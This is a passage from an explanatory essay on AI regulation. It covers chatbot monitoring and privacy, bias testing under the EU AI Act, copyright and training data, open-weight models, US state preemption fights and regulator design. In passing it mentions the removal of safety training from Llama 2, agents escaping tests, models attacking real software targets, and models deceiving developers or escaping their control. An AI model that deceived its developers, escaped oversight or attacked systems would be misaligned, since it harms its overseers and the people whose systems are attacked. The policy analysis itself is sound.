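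That may save lives, but it also means staff read more private conversations. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. If software flags 90 of the 100 and only 0.01% of everyone else, reviewers would read the messages of about 10,000 harmless people, or roughly 110 for each dangerous person flagged. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A company could instead let software block dangerous answers without keeping a record, but it might then miss someone who spread a plan over several innocent-looking requests.

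Others also want access to stored conversations. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the news publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggest that some writers could still be identified after their names were removed.

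The EU faced the same conflict when it amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake intimate pictures of real people. The recitals of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, list abuse detection among the safeguards a developer could use, and require any reporting of misuse to comply fully with privacy law. They don't specify how much monitoring would be too much.

### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

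Testing a hiring tool for bias requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. But in Europe, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are *special categories* of data, which organisations normally may not process.

There is good reason for that restriction, because officials can discriminate using the same details that would reveal discrimination in a system. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its software used nationality as one indicator when selecting claims for closer checks. The country's data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021.

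The EU's answer is a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first only developers of high-risk systems could use it. The 2026 amendment extended it to deployers and to developers of other systems, because a biased tool for awarding public permits, for example, can also shut people out. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
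- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends
- record why it needed the data

European data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the law keep allowing such processing only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text kept that test. But the exception is a limited remedy for bias because it creates no duty to test, so an employer that would rather not know can choose not to collect the data. The rule against sharing may also keep outside auditors from examining the records themselves, and early deletion could make it impossible to rerun a test when a rejected applicant sues.

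### Copyright limits that narrow the training data

The law professor Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a claim. One of her examples is a collection of about 1.6 million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a fraud. A US regulator published the emails and researchers trained software on them for years, although the staff of one disgraced company are a poor sample of how people write. Books old enough to be out of copyright are also biased, because publishers of the time printed far fewer works by women and non-white writers.

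Levendowski's remedy was to treat training as fair use, as the two Californian rulings largely did. Her argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it applies to today's models. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, then trained a small model on it that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Such text can therefore produce a competent model, but the comparison doesn't show whether that model is more or less biased. Access to a wider range of text would not have fixed Amazon's résumé scorer, which learned its bias from the company's own records.

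Licences could widen the lawful supply of data, but they would favour rich companies. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, a sum that few start-ups could match. Lawsuits favour large companies too. ROSS shut down in January 2021 because of the cost of fighting Thomson Reuters, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. A collecting society that charged for licences in proportion to revenue would reduce the disadvantage to smaller companies.

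### Open models: harder to control, easier to study

Anyone can download and alter a model whose developer has published its weights. The developer can't take those copies back or monitor how people use them. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The same year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image models to make pictures of child sexual abuse.

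Forbidding such releases would make misuse harder, but it would leave the most capable models with a few companies. It would also take away other protections. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so no developer sees what patients say. Researchers needed open weights to measure how much of *Harry Potter* Llama had memorised, and Karvonen and Marks needed access to models' internals to reduce racial bias.

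The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed these arguments in 2024 and recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. That is sensible for most models, but less so for one that could give real help with a biological weapon, because a release can't be undone. Whether to restrict a model should depend on what it can do and on whether people can already download an equally capable one from another country.

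### Causes the problems share

Some of the six problems share causes, so reducing one can help with another. Opacity is the clearest shared cause. A rejected applicant can't see how a hiring tool scored her, a novelist can't see whether a developer copied her book, and a safety tester often can't tell why a model attacked a real target.

Outsiders also have too little access, even to facts that companies know. The publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Companies choose to restrict this access, so a legislature could widen it without any advance in computer science.

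Commercial haste also contributes to several of these problems. In February 2023 Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, and its advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope. Anthropic pirated books it could have bought, and Judge Alsup's ruling quotes Amodei as wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The pressure to move quickly also gives developers a reason to shorten safety tests.

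These causes have little to do with the other problems. A completely transparent model, released after years of careful testing, could still replace a clerk. If the cameras in Nanchang had been open to inspection, they would still have scanned 60,000 people.

### Which tools work for more than one problem

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures against AI risks from 13 frameworks and sorts nearly all of them into 23 groups. Several groups, including incident reporting, auditing and whistleblower protection, could apply to more than one of the six problems.

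| Tool | Where it helps | Where it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Dangerous medical advice, wrongful arrests, agents that escape a test | Jobs nobody advertised; biased rejections that look normal one at a time |
| Outside audits | Selection rates, face-matching errors, dangerous capabilities | Job displacement; whether copying required permission |
| Whistleblower protection | Pirated training data, secret surveillance, skipped safety tests | Harms that are lawful and publicly known, such as most job losses |

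Saeri and colleagues also found that people use terms such as "red teaming" and "risk management" for quite different activities. "Audit" varies in the same way. In New York City, an audit compares the rates at which a hiring tool selects different groups, while an audit under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would check whether a developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risk.

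That bill's definition of a reportable incident is just as specialised. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A hiring tool that rejected every woman who applied would not be reportable. Congress could widen the definition, but the agency would then need staff who understand employment law as well as cyberattacks.

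Whistleblower laws have similar limits. In October 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so someone with Balaji's complaint would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law may be the better model because it protects people who report a breach of any statute.

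### The EU's single law

The EU AI Act comes closest to one law covering all six problems. It sorts AI systems by use into four tiers, from banned to unregulated. A separate chapter sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to their capabilities.

| Part of the Act | Main rule | Problems it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Some surveillance, and since 2 December 2026 nudification apps |
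| High risk | Risk management, good data, human oversight, accuracy | Bias; police use of face recognition; errors in sensitive uses |
| Limited risk | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Hallucination, slightly |
| Minimal risk | No new duties | None |
| General-purpose models | Copyright policy and a summary of training data; risk assessment for the most capable | Copyright; catastrophic and existential risk |

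The table shows that the Act is in effect several laws under one title. A developer's copyright policy and an employer's duty to oversee hiring software share almost nothing except the definition of AI. Although the Act regulates software that decides whom to dismiss, it does not cover job displacement, even when software makes a whole department unnecessary.

A single statute also lets a delay in one part hold up others. High-risk systems need technical standards, which the European Commission requested in May 2023 and wanted by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The delay helped push the rules for hiring and other listed uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028.

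The 2026 amendment also gives more weight to older, specialised laws by letting the Commission limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements where a product law protects people at least as well. Another change softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is too harsh on the wider exception for bias testing, which gives deployers a legal power they lacked, but it is fair about the late standards, which still have to be written despite the postponed deadline.

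A single law can have several regulators. National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act would have centralised more of this work in the AI Office, according to IPEX, a database of EU parliamentary documents.

### Britain's many regulators and one institute

Britain has no general law on AI. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government white paper set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, with a central team to share methods and watch for new risks. The data protection regulator could therefore pursue Clearview without waiting for a new law.

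The arrangement works only where a regulator exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator able to oversee AI. Frontier models are another gap, because their use isn't limited to one field.

The AI Safety Institute partly fills this gap, since it tests models but has no power to block them. When the government set it up in November 2023, its planned work covered bias and other effects on society, dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government then dropped bias from its work, ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

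There is a reasonable case for this change. Discovering that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project takes different skills from comparing how a hiring tool treats women and men. Dropping bias also left the Equality Act in force. But a government can narrow one body's remit safely only if another has the money and expertise to take over the work, and no other British body received a comparable technical team for bias. The change also took only one announcement, and if one agency handled all six problems, a government could drop any of them just as easily.

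### What counts as a "state AI law"?

American states have mostly written laws for one subject at a time, such as hiring software, training data or chatbots for children. Each law can fit its problem closely, but a company that operates nationally may face dozens of definitions and deadlines. The proposed solution is *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill exempted laws that treated AI like other technology. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because her state had recently protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for such laws and for child safety, then abandoned it because the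 exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The table compares that moratorium with the much narrower FRONTIER Act. Some of the state laws listed are newer than the moratorium proposal, but they show how much its wording would have covered.

| State law | Subject | Would the ten-year moratorium have blocked it? | Would the FRONTIER Act override it? |
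|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's original 2024 act | Bias in hiring and other decisions | Yes | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Deepfakes of people's voices | Possibly | No |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots and children | Yes | No |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Face data | Probably not, because it applies with or without AI | No |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

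A senator could want one national rule for frontier models and still want Tennessee to protect its singers, but the moratorium combined both questions in a single vote.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025. Donald Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that a defence bill was not the best place for preemption (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous".

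The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would not override state rules on child safety, data centres, or states' own purchase and use of AI. It did not exempt rules on hiring bias, and its exemptions applied only to the draft law, not to the lawsuits or the threat to funding.

An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but it can discourage one. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the funding threat influenced Virginia's legislators to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

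In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The reasoning, already suggested in the December order, is that a law against unequal results might force a developer to change accurate output and so deceive its customers. On this reasoning, the remedy for false statements conflicts with the remedy for bias. The argument is weak for hiring tools, because their scores are predictions that may be wrong, not statements of established fact. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

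Congress does have that authority, and it received several broad proposals in 2026. The White House's March framework had seven parts, beginning with child safety, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Blackburn proposed "one federal rulebook" that would impose a duty of care on developers, protect children and creators, and end Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

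In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), including California's law on disclosing training data (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A bill presented mainly as a safety measure would therefore have removed a source of evidence for copyright owners.

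On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

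Obernolte and Trahan then separated the frontier rules from the rest and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. In return, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. They could still regulate deployers, protect children and apply their general laws.

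In November Trahan went further and called for *floor preemption*, under which stricter state laws would survive. Suppose federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident. A federal floor would replace California's 15-day deadline but let New York keep its 72-hour one, whereas a ceiling would hold every state to seven days. If one law had a shorter deadline and the other had larger fines, a court or agency would have to decide which protects people more.

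At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law broadly overriding state AI laws. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes the House more likely to support a federal minimum standard, but Jung argues that any preemption will need support from both parties. The case for preemption is stronger if it covers only frontier models, because a frontier model is the same product in every state and its developer gains a lot from one set of tests. Hiring, policing and schooling happen locally, under laws that already differ between states.

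### One regulator, many, or only existing law?

People who want a single AI regulator argue that experts are scarce. One agency could pay for a strong technical team, notice when the same model causes trouble in banks and hospitals, and give the public one place to report it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in 2023 for a new agency to license advanced AI.

Stanford HAI warns that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict agencies that already have powers over AI. An employer accused of bias might face both the new agency and the existing equal employment commission, which could define fairness differently. Lobbyists, or a president who wants to change regulatory priorities, would also have only one agency to target.

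Sector regulators avoid some of this because they know their fields. The Food and Drug Administration can judge a tool that reads X-rays against other ways of reading them. Sector regulators are weaker on problems that cross sectors. None of them is responsible for a model that might escape its developer's control, and each would have to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

A third group would rely on existing law. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues that law on fraud, negligence and discrimination has no exemption for AI, and that judges learn more from real disputes than legislators do from imagined ones. He adds that officials get blamed for visible accidents but not for delaying useful products, so they tend to be too cautious. He would accept a new rule against a harm that hasn't happened yet if lawmakers named the danger,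 showed why current law falls short and tailored the remedy to fit.

That is a good test, and the six problems get different results. Hallucination mostly doesn't justify a new statute, since Air Canada and the lawyers in the Avianca case lost under existing law. Bias needs a modest addition to the law, because applicants can't sue over scores they never learn about. Copyright already has a working law, though courts are still deciding its limits. Catastrophic risk easily justifies a new statute, because a bankrupt developer couldn't compensate the victims of a pandemic. Chisholm's default works poorly for job displacement and much surveillance, because judges can't develop the law case by case when nobody has broken it.

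The best division of labour probably combines all three approaches. One technical body could test models, collect incident reports and lend specialists to other agencies. Employment, privacy and medical regulators would keep their own powers, and a separate law would cover frontier models. The technical body's duties should be set in statute, so that a minister can't drop one of the problems just by announcing it.
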